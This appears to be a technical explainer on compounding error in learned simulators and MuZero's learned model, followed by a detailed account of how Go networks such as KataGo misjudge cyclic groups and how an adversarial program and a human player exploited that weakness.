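Suppose a system moves from state x(t) to x(t+1) = F(x(t)), where F is the true step. A learned step f produces the rollout y(t+1) = f(y(t)) from the same starting state. Let e(t) be the distance between y(t) and x(t).

The derivation needs two numbers. The first, ε, is the largest error f makes in one step from a true state. The second, L, is the sensitivity of f: if two inputs are a distance d apart, their outputs are at most L × d apart. The distance after the next step is then at most the sum of two parts:

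e(t+1) ≤ |f(y(t)) − f(x(t))| + |f(x(t)) − F(x(t))| ≤ L e(t) + ε

The old error grows or shrinks by a factor of up to L, and the step adds up to ε. Starting from no error, the bound is ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. After n steps the series adds up to

e(n) ≤ ε (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

If L is 1, the fraction is undefined, but every term in the series is ε, so the sum is nε. *ATLAS* (2026) gives the same proof for planning with learned models. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derives a similar bound for models that output probabilities, and cites 1972 work by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz as an early observation of the problem.

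The table shows the bound as a multiple of ε.

| Sensitivity L | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 16 | 1,164 | 137,796 |

With L = 0.9, the error never exceeds ten times ε, however long the rollout. With L = 1.1, halving ε through better training extends a long rollout by only about seven steps before the error bound reaches the same value. Real errors can be smaller than these bounds because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

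Training reduces ε because it compares f with F on true states. But L also depends on how f behaves on the states in its own rollout, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Testing single steps from true states therefore gives little information about L.

### Chaos and wrong steps

A rollout can also go wrong because its starting state was slightly off. *Heterogeneous Interaction Modeling With Reduced Accumulated Error for Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction* (2024) includes both sources of error in one bound:

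e(n) ≤ Lⁿ e(0) + ε (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

In a chaotic system, the first term alone is enough to ruin a forecast. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop anything before the decimal point, and repeat. A model that uses this exact rule has an ε of 0, but the rule doubles small errors at every step. If the starting number is wrong by a millionth, the error passes one half after 19 steps, so even someone who knows the true rule can't predict this system for long.

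In the opposite case, a planet follows a circular orbit of radius 1, and the learned step turns it by the right angle but moves it 0.1 percent further out each time. The true law is a rotation, so a small starting error would stay the same size under it. After 1,000 learned steps, however, the planet is at 2.7 times its proper distance. With ε = 0.001 and L = 1.001, the bound gives 1.72, which is exactly the error that occurs.

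To distinguish model error from chaos, researchers can run the true law from two nearly identical starting states. If those runs diverge as fast as the model diverges from reality, the model may be as good as any model could be. A better test for chaotic systems is whether a long rollout visits the right kinds of state in the right proportions, just as a climate model should produce realistic winters without predicting the weather on a given day.

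A model can make good one-step predictions and still get long-run proportions wrong. Suppose sunny weather turns rainy with a probability of 1 percent a day, and rainy weather turns sunny with the same probability, so that half of all days are sunny. If a model learns the first probability correctly but learns 2 percent for the change from rainy to sunny, its one-day predictions are never off by more than one percentage point, but two thirds of the days in its long rollouts are sunny. *Towards Infinitely Long Neural Simulations* (2026) therefore treats one-step error and the error in long-run proportions as separate quantities, and reports that changing the amount of noise in its method lowers one but raises the other.

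Some recent work tries to predict error growth before running a long rollout. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) uses the network's Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The Jacobian's largest eigenvalue is roughly the factor by which the fastest-growing pattern of errors increases per step.

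This factor can miss temporary growth in errors. *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts* (Pervez and Locatello, 2026) identifies such growth as a cause of drift. Suppose a model has two kinds of error, u and v. Each halves at every step, but ten times the previous value of v is also added to u. If u starts at 0 and v at 1, u is 10 after one step, 10 after two, 7.5 after three and 5 after four. Both errors eventually shrink toward zero, but by then the rollout may have reached states where the model no longer works. Networks trained on a few hundred steps, with a penalty that limits such growth, stayed among realistic states for thousands of steps.

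### When the one-step prediction is already perfect

Wang, Cai and Hong (2026), in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, give an example in which the step has nothing left to learn. A number x changes by the rule

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + noise

where the noise is a fresh random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction of the next value is 0.9 x(t), and training found a coefficient of 0.9001. Repeating the step K times predicts 0.9ᴷ x(t), but the real series has received K doses of noise by then. The expected squared error is (1 − 0.81ᴷ)/0.19.

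| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured squared error | 0.998 | 1.813 | 3.007 | 4.298 | 5.100 |

Using the exact coefficient gives the same figures, and training on eight-step errors doesn't help. The usual way of training hides the increase in error because it gives the model the true value before every prediction, so the error is still 0.998 at the sixteenth step.

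No predictor given only the current value could do better, so the increase isn't a failure to learn the rule. But the rollout stops resembling the real system. If x starts at 5, the predictions shrink to 0.9 after 16 steps and then towards 0, while the real series keeps fluctuating. Adding a fresh random number at every step makes the rollout realistic again, but it roughly doubles the squared error at long range because the rollout and the real series then fluctuate independently. A model that minimises squared error will therefore tend to produce rollouts that fluctuate too little.

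If the rule is nonlinear, repeating the best one-step prediction can get even the average wrong. Suppose z(t+1) = z(t)² + noise, where the noise has mean 0 and variance 1, and z(t) = 0. The best one-step prediction is 0, and repeating the step gives 0 again. But the noise makes the next value positive or negative, and its square is positive either way, so the true average two steps ahead is 1.

Missing information about the state does more damage. Wang, Cai and Hong simulated a point circling a centre and gave a network only its horizontal position. As with the planets in the previous section, one position doesn't reveal which way the point is moving. The network's squared error rose from 0.165 at one step to 2.27 at eight. A network given the last eight positions had an error of 0.009 at one step and only 0.056 at sixteen. Training this second network on eight-step rollouts instead of single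 steps reduced its sixteen-step error only to 0.053, so the first network's larger errors came from the missing state information.

### Learned simulators

Engineers have good reasons to repeat learned steps anyway, since conventional simulators can take years to build and a lot of computing power to run. In *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020) simulated water, sand and a thick, mouldable material called goop. Their network treats the material as thousands of particles and links those that are close together. In each of several rounds, a small network uses the distance between linked particles and other properties to compute the messages they send each other. After these rounds, the full network outputs each particle's acceleration, and an ordinary formula updates the velocities and positions.

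The same small networks apply to every particle, so the learned step doesn't depend on the number of particles. Simulators trained only on single steps worked for thousands of steps and with at least ten times as many particles as in training. Othello-GPT can't provide this kind of evidence for a learned local rule.

The researchers found that a simulator trained only on true states can go wrong quickly in a rollout, because its first small error produces an unfamiliar input, which leads to a larger error, and so on. They added a little random noise to the velocities in the training data and adjusted the targets so that the network learned to correct it. The noise that steadied the orbit forecasts in the previous section works similarly.

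The results also show that one-step error is a poor guide to error over a whole rollout. In two dimensions, the mean squared error for one step was 2.8 billionths for water and 2.9 billionths for goop, but over whole rollouts it was 0.0174 for water and 0.0019 for goop. The water rollouts were two and a half times as long, which explains part of the difference. Water is also chaotic, while a thick material damps disturbances. Researchers now often report both kinds of error. *TRACE* (2026), a simulator for grains, has one test that restores the true state every 20 steps and another that never does.

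Another remedy is to avoid repetition. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) trains a model to predict the state several steps ahead directly from the present state and the planned actions. One part of the error bound then grows linearly with the number of steps instead of quadratically. But the model has no step that can be repeated indefinitely, so it lacks some of what makes a recursive rule useful.

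Conservation laws offer a way to keep repeating a learned step. *Conservative Discrete Structure Stabilizes Autoregressive Rollouts* (2026) explains that if the step slightly changes a conserved quantity, the changes can accumulate. If every step adds 0.001 to the energy, 1,000 steps add 1, whereas changes of that size in random directions mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.03.

*Prediction Is Not Physics* reports that the energy in its model's rollouts varied 7,500 to 36,000 times more than in the true motion, although the predicted positions and speeds were close to the true ones. This ratio exaggerates the problem because the true energy varies only through rounding, so almost any error is enormous by comparison. The pendulum's energy typically varied by 0.023 in the rollouts, while it can differ by more than 10 between one swing and another. However, these rollouts covered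 only one second of motion.

In *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran much longer rollouts of three bodies attracting one another. They trained five models on single steps and measured drift, the change in the true energy divided by its starting value.

| Model | Drift, 100 steps | Drift, 500 steps | Drift, 2,000 steps | Failed runs, of 192 |
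|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 2.6 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 61 |
| Light penalty for changing the energy | 3.3 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 123 |
| Heavy penalty for changing the energy | 0.011 | 0.33 | 115 to over 10,000 | 0 |
| Network that outputs rates of change | 0.08 | 300 to 4,000 | over 10,000 | 0 |
| Learned energy with conserving steps | 0.40 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 0 |

A run failed if it ended in numbers too large for the computer to represent. The last model is a Hamiltonian network, like those in the previous section, with a numerical method that nearly conserves an energy close to the learned one. It was the only model to stay within bounds, but its drift of 7.1 means the true energy was off by 710 percent. The model with the heavy penalty did far better for the first 500 steps and then failed. Training noise also only delayed the drift of a graph-network simulator in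 these experiments.

A model can be stable without having learned the law of gravity. When the researchers made gravity repulsive by reversing the sign of its strength G, the stable model still predicted attraction. A version whose force was G times a learned function of the positions followed the reversed law, because a negative G reverses the force. A graph network with the same feature also followed the reversed law, but its rollouts blew up. Stability and the correct response to a new law thus came from different parts of the design, and people had supplied both. Making the force proportional to G can also cause errors: when the true force depended on G², a model with this feature fitted the training data well but wrongly reversed the force when G changed sign.

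Long stable rollouts are nevertheless becoming more common. In *Autoregressive One-Step Generative Modeling for Dynamical System Forecasting* (2026), models that sample each new state from a learned distribution remained stable and plausible for 9,998 frames after training on sequences of only 320. Competing networks were more accurate for the first few frames but then lost fine detail. The review *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) predicts that every learned simulator will eventually diverge on sufficiently hard problems. Systems that repeat themselves or settle down are much easier to simulate. Some learned simulators accumulate error more slowly than the conventional program that produced their training data. For generated video and interactive worlds, the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) calls drift the main engineering obstacle, and 80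 of the 200 papers it covers list stability as a main contribution.

### How MuZero plans

Board games have no rounding or measurement errors, but a learned step can still get a position wrong. MuZero, a program from DeepMind, is the best-known test of whether such a step is good enough for planning. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe its three functions, which are all neural networks:

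- The representation function h turns recent observations, such as the last eight Go boards, into a hidden state s₀, a large array of numbers.
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible move, and outputs the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and outputs a policy, meaning a probability for each move, and a value, which in Go is the expected result of the game.

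To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves that have a high average value so far, or that the policy favours and the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, it applies g once to get the hidden state and f once to get a value. It then includes this value in the averages of all the moves that led there. After 800 simulations in Go, MuZero chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one.

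MuZero learns from games against itself. During training, it takes a position from a recorded game, applies g to the next five moves the players made, and compares its outputs with three targets at every step. The policy should match how often the search tried each move, the value should match the final result of the game, and the reward should match the reward the player received. In Atari video games, where episodes are long, the value target instead combines the next few rewards with a later estimate from the search. The loss is the sum of these errors over all the steps, plus a small penalty for large weights, and no term in it requires the hidden state to contain a board.

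In Go, MuZero, which searches with a learned model, became slightly stronger than its predecessor AlphaZero, which uses a perfect simulator of the game. It also kept up with AlphaZero when both searched for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari games, longer searches stopped helping after about 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate than in Go.

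### Which rules MuZero receives

Schrittwieser and colleagues' claim that MuZero needs no knowledge of the game rules is true of the positions it considers in its search, but not of the games it plays.

| Task | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Update the board after a real move | rules | rules |
| List the legal moves in the current position | rules | rules |
| End and score a real game | rules | rules |
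| Update a position within the search | rules | learned |
| Exclude illegal moves within the search | rules | learned |
| Recognise the end of the game within the search | rules | learned |

When a player captures a chain in a real game, the game software removes the stones and gives MuZero the new board, so MuZero, unlike Othello-GPT, never has to work out the board from a long list of moves. Its search can include illegal moves or continue after the game has ended. Training makes illegal moves unlikely, because they never occur in the recorded games, and teaches the network to keep the value unchanged after the game ends. KataGo, covered in the next section, uses the real rules throughout its search, as AlphaZero does.

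### Value equivalence

Strong play doesn't show that g has learned how stones move on and off the board, because MuZero needs a model that is correct only in a weaker sense. A policy π is any way of choosing moves, and its value v(π, s) is the total reward to expect from state s when following it, usually with later rewards counting for less. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, call a model proper value equivalent for a set of policies if

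v(π, s) in the model = v(π, s) in the real environment

for every state s and every policy π in the set. They prove that if this holds for all policies without random choices, the best plan in the model is also the best plan in the real environment.

Many different models can meet this condition, so a model can be perfect for planning and still have the wrong rules. If the background of a video game has no effect on the score, a model can change the background in any way. Grimm and colleagues trained a model of a small grid world in which an agent moves between four rooms. The model contained many diagonal moves that are impossible in the real grid, but it gave the right value for every policy because its errors balanced out.

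MuZero doesn't have this guarantee. Grimm and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, reducing MuZero's loss makes its model more nearly value equivalent for one policy, the one it currently plays. But planning is useful because it can improve on the current policy, and that requires the model to also be accurate about moves MuZero rarely makes.

### Moves the model hasn't seen

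*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this in three simple environments: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. It compared the rewards that MuZero's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards in the real environment. Even for MuZero's own policy, the predictions were accurate only over a few steps, and the error grew with each further step. The error was also larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. In the first two environments, models from early in training were also badly wrong about the better policies that MuZero learned later.

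The researchers then let the search try all actions equally instead of favouring those that MuZero's policy recommends. This worked with the true model, but with the learned model it worked only to some degree for the pole and failed completely for the spacecraft and Breakout. The policy therefore saves time and also keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate.

This test was harder than MuZero's normal search. To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model. For the spacecraft, these rollouts ran for up to 128 steps, although training had covered only 10. The researchers didn't test Go, where MuZero's model seems to be better.

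### Decoding the hidden boards

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) studied Go on a 9×9 board, Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row, and three Atari games. They trained small versions of MuZero together with a decoder, an extra network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen. The decoder didn't weaken MuZero's play.

The decoded Go and Gomoku boards were accurate after a few applications of g but blurred by the twentieth. Atari screens got worse sooner, especially small moving objects. In the Gomoku search trees, the boards also blurred after impossible moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point. Yet the predicted winner remained accurate for about ten moves after the game should have ended. Evidently, a predicted value can stay accurate after the decoded board has blurred, as value equivalence allows.

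Guei and colleagues conclude that the dynamics network learns the rules of the board games well. They show that decoded boards from ordinary games stay close to the real ones, but this is much weaker evidence than showing that g captures chains correctly in unusual positions. Training the decoder together with MuZero also encourages hidden states that contain the board, so a standard MuZero may represent it less fully. Some of the blur may come from the decoder, which was trained on at most five applications of g.

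MuZero can play well despite the drift because its search averages many values. In Go, the error of a single value grew with the number of applications of g, but some values were too high and others too low. The average over 15 successive steps, about the depth of a tree with 400 simulations, was therefore much more accurate. So larger searches kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse once the search used thousands of simulations.

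Averaging cancels errors only when some are too high and others too low. In Pong, the values were consistently too high or consistently too low, so averaging made no difference, although the errors were too small to affect play. If a Go network misjudged whether a chain could survive, it would probably make the same mistake in most positions with that chain, so a larger search tree would repeat the error more often without cancelling it.

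## Go: how networks misjudge groups that form a loop

Researchers have found an error of this kind in KataGo. The program plays Go far better than any human, but it badly misjudges cyclic groups, whose stones form a closed loop.

KataGo's search uses the real rules, so its network doesn't have to learn how capture works. Ordinary code also computes some facts about each position and passes them to the network as inputs. For example, it marks chains with one, two or three liberties, and stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) explains that Go networks tend to make mistakes about liberties and ladders without these inputs.

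The network still has to learn which groups will survive. This depends more on eyes than on the number of liberties, since a group with many liberties can be doomed and one with few can be safe. An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. An opposing stone placed there has no liberties, so the opponent can play there only when the eye is the group's last liberty and the move captures the group. A group with two separate eyes is therefore safe, because neither can be the last liberty while the other is empty.

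KataGo learns to judge groups by playing against itself and training its network to predict who wins each game and who ends up owning each point on the board. A group can consist of several chains that the opponent cannot separate, so the network has to determine which stones belong together and how many eyes and liberties they have between them. A group is recursive in the same way as a chain, but its boundaries are less exact.

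### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to find weaknesses in KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position, but it had no access to the weights and had to win with legal moves. It learned much as KataGo did, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. It trained only on its own moves, so it didn't learn to imitate its opponent. In its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

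An adversary that loses every game learns little, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo that played without search. They switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Once the adversary could beat the final version, they let KataGo search more and more positions per move, up to 131,072.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. It secured one corner, left a few stray stones in KataGo's much larger territory, and passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer scoring rules, KataGo got no points for the empty area around the stray stones. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Go players doubted whether this was a real weakness, since human players would have agreed that KataGo had won. The researchers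 blocked this strategy with a fixed rule against passing early and trained a new adversary, which learned to capture cyclic groups.

This second adversary needed about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo and less than 2 percent as many games. The table shows its results against KataGo without the rule against passing.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
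|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary searched only 600 positions per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo without search plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and that it plays better than every human once it searches more than 128 positions per move. Searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

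The adversary is a weak player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it, and it had a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games on a public server. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than playing better overall.

### How KataGo loses

In a typical game, KataGo's predicted chance of winning passed 90 percent before move 10. At move 20, the adversary started to build a small group in one quarter of the board that looked dead by normal standards. KataGo surrounded it with stones that joined into a loop. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded the loop from outside. KataGo could still have saved its stones until move 189, with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found, but it played elsewhere and lost the whole group.

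In most of the games that Wang and colleagues examined, KataGo's predicted chance of winning stayed above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. In the sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary usually won by more than 100 points when it captured the loop and lost by more than 120 when it failed.

Search should help once a line of play reaches the capture, because the network then evaluates a board without the captured stones. But the network makes the same mistake in the earlier positions, and its policy guides the search, so the search has to reach the capture despite that guidance.

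To see how much search this takes, the researchers chose ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move after searching 1,600 positions. It chose a winning move in two of the ten when it searched 5,000 positions, and in eight when it searched 500,000. The adversary adapted to stronger opponents by setting longer traps. KataGo's last chance to escape came on average about six moves before the capture when it searched 1,600 positions, and about eight moves before when it searched ten million. In five positions from games in which KataGo had searched a million positions, it still chose a losing move every time when it searched a billion.

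### Other programs and human players

Other Go programs share this weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both of which play better than any human. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage, because its search still used KataGo's network to predict both programs' replies.

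People have had more success. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the attack without a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that someone else was running on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. He used the same method to beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched 100,000 positions per move. Others have since used it against ELF OpenGo, Fine Art and Sai.

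A person can learn the attack, so it doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves. The player builds a small living group inside KataGo's area, lets KataGo surround it, loosely surrounds KataGo's surrounding stones, and then fills their liberties while KataGo plays elsewhere. The attack needs space, since the adversary made loops and won games only on boards of at least 12×12.

David Wu, who created KataGo, tested the networks of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions with cyclic groups. He reports in a comment on the blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that all three misjudged these groups as badly as KataGo does. Different people trained these networks separately, so the error probably comes from something they share. All are convolutional networks that learned from self-play.

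### Counting liberties by passing messages

In another comment on the same post, Wu offers an explanation based on how convolutional networks work. A 3×3 layer passes information only between neighbouring points, so a network that counts the liberties of a long chain has to pass partial counts from stone to stone. A simple method could be to add each stone's liberties to the count arriving from one side and pass the total to the other.

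In a simplified version, every stone sends a message to each neighbouring stone of its colour in every layer. The message is the sender's number of liberties (the empty points next to it) plus the messages it just received from its other neighbours. Leaving out the recipient's own message prevents a count from returning immediately to the stone that sent it. A stone's estimate of the whole chain's liberties is its own number of liberties plus all the messages it received in the latest layer.

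In a straight line of three stones in the middle of an empty board, the end stones have three liberties each and the middle one has two, for a total of eight. The left stone sends 3 to the middle stone, which adds its own 2 and sends 5 to the right stone. The right stone adds its own 3 and gets 8, the correct total. Further layers don't change this total, because the left stone has no other neighbours whose counts it could pass on.

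Four stones in a 2×2 square also have eight liberties, two each. But they form a loop, since each stone touches two others.

| Layers so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of three: estimate at an end stone | 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Line of three: estimate at the middle stone | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Square of four: estimate at any stone | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |

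Messages keep circulating around the square, and each layer adds four liberties that are already in the stone's count. The method works on any chain shaped like a tree, which may branch but never forms a loop, provided that no empty point touches two of the chain's stones. On a loop, the estimate grows with every additional layer.

Flood fill avoids this problem by marking the stones it has visited. Wu describes two definitions of a chain's liberties that a network could learn. One is the number of distinct empty points next to the chain. The other is a recursive sum, in which each stone's total is its own liberties plus the totals of the stones beyond it. A program can make the sum correct for loops by recording the points it has visited, but this takes extra memory and is harder to learn. If Wu is right, the network repeats a step, as a recursive rule requires, but doesn't keep the record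 needed to make the result correct.

Real networks do not make this mistake with a 2×2 square, because a few layers are enough to recognise such a small shape as a whole. Small loops, such as the stones around a single eye, are also extremely common in training. Wu's explanation concerns large loops, like the one below. The diagram shows part of a larger board, where X is Black and O is White. White's outer stones are safe, and White controls the points just beyond the four gaps.

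```
    a b c d e f g h i
7   O O O O . O O O O
6   O X X X X X X X O
5   O X O O O O O X O
4   . X O . O . O X .
3   O X O O O O O X O
2   O X X X X X X X O
1   O O O O . O O O O
```

The white group inside has two eyes, at d4 and f4, so Black can't capture it. The black loop has 20 stones and only four liberties, at a4, e7, i4 and e1. White can fill them one at a time, and Black can't gain any more, so the loop is dead.

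Under the simplified method, the stone at b4 starts with an estimate of 1. After five layers, messages from the top and the bottom have raised it to 3. After ten layers it is 5, because the liberty at i4 has been counted twice, once from each direction. The estimate is 9 after 20 layers and 17 after 40. If a white stone replaces the black one at h5, the loop becomes an open line of 19 stones. The line still has four liberties and is still dead, but the estimate at b4 now reaches 4 after ten layers and stays there.

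The example leaves out a lot. A network doesn't have to store whole numbers, and its estimates could level off instead of growing forever. Each layer has its own weights, so training has to find each step of the procedure separately. An empty point that touches two stones of the same chain needs a correction even without a loop, and Wu's recursive sum includes one. KataGo can also combine information from the whole board in a single layer, but that summary alone doesn't show which stones belong together.

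Extra layers help with the depth limits discussed earlier because they let information travel further. Here they could do harm, because they would give messages time to go round the loop more often.

### Opening the loop

The best evidence for Wu's explanation comes from small changes to the board. When Wu edited positions that KataGo misjudged so that the surrounding group no longer linked back to itself, the error disappeared, even though the inner group was still surrounded. This counts against the simpler explanation that the network overrates any group that encloses an enemy group. Wu also found that it made no difference whether most of the liberties were inside or outside the loop.

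Wang and colleagues similarly opened a loop by swapping the colours of one or two stones, or moving a stone by one point, while keeping the rest of the position the same. These changes did not affect any group's prospects, the number of liberties each stone had, or the best moves. Yet in two of their pairs of boards, many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two boards very differently. KataGo receives liberty counts as inputs, and these were the same for both boards, so the error must have arisen in the network's own calculations.

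The researchers also compared the network's internal values when the loop was closed and when it was open. A convolutional layer stores its results in channels, which are grids with one number for each point on the board. In layer 26, a few channels had very different values across the whole board depending on whether the loop was closed, and earlier layers showed no comparable difference. When the researchers changed a stone in a position where the loop was already open, these channels no longer stood out. The same channels also differed between the original network and a later version that had trained on cyclic groups. The researchers suspect that the error begins in earlier layers and is only most visible in layer 26.

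These experiments show that closed loops cause the error, but they don't show that the network counts anything twice. Neither Wu nor Wang and colleagues identified the partial counts inside a network. KataGo also seems to misjudge some loops with a stone missing. This fits the simple version of the explanation poorly, because messages that travel only between touching stones would stop at the gap. The network may treat stones as connected whenever the opponent can't easily separate them, as human players do. Messages could then cross the gap, but it would be harder to say which positions would disprove the explanation.

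Wu was more than 70 percent confident that the explanation is broadly right, even if some details are wrong. In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he said people are still not entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

### Eyes

A network could count eyes in the same way. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu, posting as lightvector, describes a procedure that starts anywhere on a group and follows it in every direction, adding up eyes and liberties until it reaches the ends. The procedure never reaches an end on a large loop, so it can count the same eye two, three or four times.

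Counting an eye twice distorts a network's judgement more than counting a liberty twice. Groups with two eyes survive almost regardless of what surrounds them, so a network that counts one eye twice will very confidently predict that the group is safe. A group with many liberties can still die if it has no eyes and its neighbours are safe, so the effect of overcounting liberties depends more on the position. KataGo's inputs also mark chains with three or fewer liberties. Double-counted eyes would therefore better explain why KataGo remains so confident when a loop is about to run out of liberties.

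A rule of thumb for recognising false eyes can also fail when a group forms a loop. A false eye looks like an eye, but the stones around it are not all connected elsewhere. The opponent can threaten to capture some of them, and the owner then has to fill the eye to save them. The rule is that an eye in the middle of the board is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it.

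This rule of thumb can be wrong on a loop, because the stones on either side of the eye may be connected around the rest of the loop. The opponent then can't capture one side separately, and the eye is as good as a real one. Go players call a group that survives with two such eyes a two-headed dragon. A network that relied on the rule of thumb would underestimate this group, while one that counted eyes twice would overestimate other loops, so training on loops has to correct errors in both directions. Wu says that two-headed dragons confuse people at first too, but that they usually understand quickly once someone explains the idea.

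### Why self-play didn't correct the error

Wu estimates that fewer than one game in a thousand contains a large cyclic group that isn't already safe for some other reason. In professional Go, a notable case comes up only every few years and tends to make the news. A procedure that fails only on such groups therefore works in more than 99.9 percent of games. Some of the loops it misjudges survive anyway, so the final result doesn't reveal the mistake.

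The version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million games. If Wu's upper limit also holds for self-play, as many as 57,000 of them could have contained a group that forms a loop. A person would need far fewer examples to learn how to judge these groups. But training adjusts the network to reduce its average error, and because loops are rare, a correct procedure for them would barely reduce that average. It would also use up capacity that could improve judgement in ordinary positions.

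Self-play may also have kept the error in place. If both players overrate loops, neither is likely to attack one, so few games will show that the attack works. The adversary, by contrast, was rewarded for exploiting any mistake that KataGo made repeatedly. Its network had only 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40, yet it learned to create and capture loops. This suggests that convolutional networks can learn to handle at least some cyclic groups if they train on enough of them, but it doesn't show that they can learn a rule for all loops, since the adversary kept making similar ones.

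Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post about KataGo's development, lists unusual shapes and long-distance fights as known weaknesses of otherwise superhuman programs. Cyclic groups often involve both. Wu has since added cyclic groups to KataGo's training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this remedy and a change of architecture, which the next section covers.

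### Ladders in Leela Zero

Ladders raise a similar problem because they can also depend on distant stones. KataGo's code works out ladders for its network, but Leela Zero's network receives only the recent positions and whose turn it is, so it had to learn whatever it does about ladders.

In 2023, a researcher traced how Leela Zero's network judges ladders, using 50 pairs of boards with the start of a ladder. In each pair, one board also had a ladder breaker, a stone in the ladder's path that lets the defender escape. The network typically gave the attacker's next move in the ladder a probability of about 40 percent without a breaker and about 3 percent with one.

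Most of this difference depended on a single channel. The researcher ran the network on a board without a breaker, but replaced that channel's values in the first five blocks with those from the board with one. This alone produced 80 percent of the drop, measured on a logarithmic scale. The next most important channel produced 16 percent. Information in Leela Zero can travel only two points per block, and the channel responded to the breaker about as soon as information from it could have arrived.

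The channel seems to detect whether the defender has a stone in a certain diagonal direction, while other parts of the network determine whether that matters. When the researcher moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the network's choice of move changed completely but the channel's values hardly changed, so the channel doesn't detect ladders as such. Ladders that run in the other three directions seem to have similar channels.

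The network probably doesn't play out the ladder one move at a time. It doesn't need to for a simple ladder, where a stone in the path settles the result and checking for that stone is a legitimate shortcut. But the network was less accurate on ladders that started out shorter or longer than those in the main test. Long ladders are rare in real games because the player who would lose one usually stops early. Since the rule for a ladder is the same at every length, the network seems more likely to be using a heuristic that fits common cases.

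### Miscounts without a loop

Networks also miscount the liberties of groups that don't form a loop. Leela Zero's users have collected positions in which the program fails to detect that a large group has only one liberty left. The adversary exploited similar mistakes in KataGo before it began using loops. About 40 percent of the way through its training, it was beating KataGo without search by letting it build a huge group with very few liberties and surrounding that group with many small fights. KataGo often filled one of the group's last two liberties itself, to keep two parts connected, and lost the whole group. Most of these groups didn't form a loop.

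Wu's explanation for loops doesn't cover these cases. They suggest that the networks combine many heuristics for judging groups, and that this combination can fail in several ways, including double counting on loops. The other failures were easier to correct, though, since the earlier attack almost never worked once KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Wang and colleagues also built a position by hand in which Black can win by following a very simple rule. Black has several separate columns of stones, with two empty points between neighbouring columns. Whenever White plays in one of these gaps, Black has to fill the other point. If White plays elsewhere, Black can connect any two columns. Once all the columns are connected, Black captures a large white group. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40 percent of the games. The researchers suggest that it is difficult for KataGo to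 follow the rule over many moves without a single mistake.

### Fighting liberties

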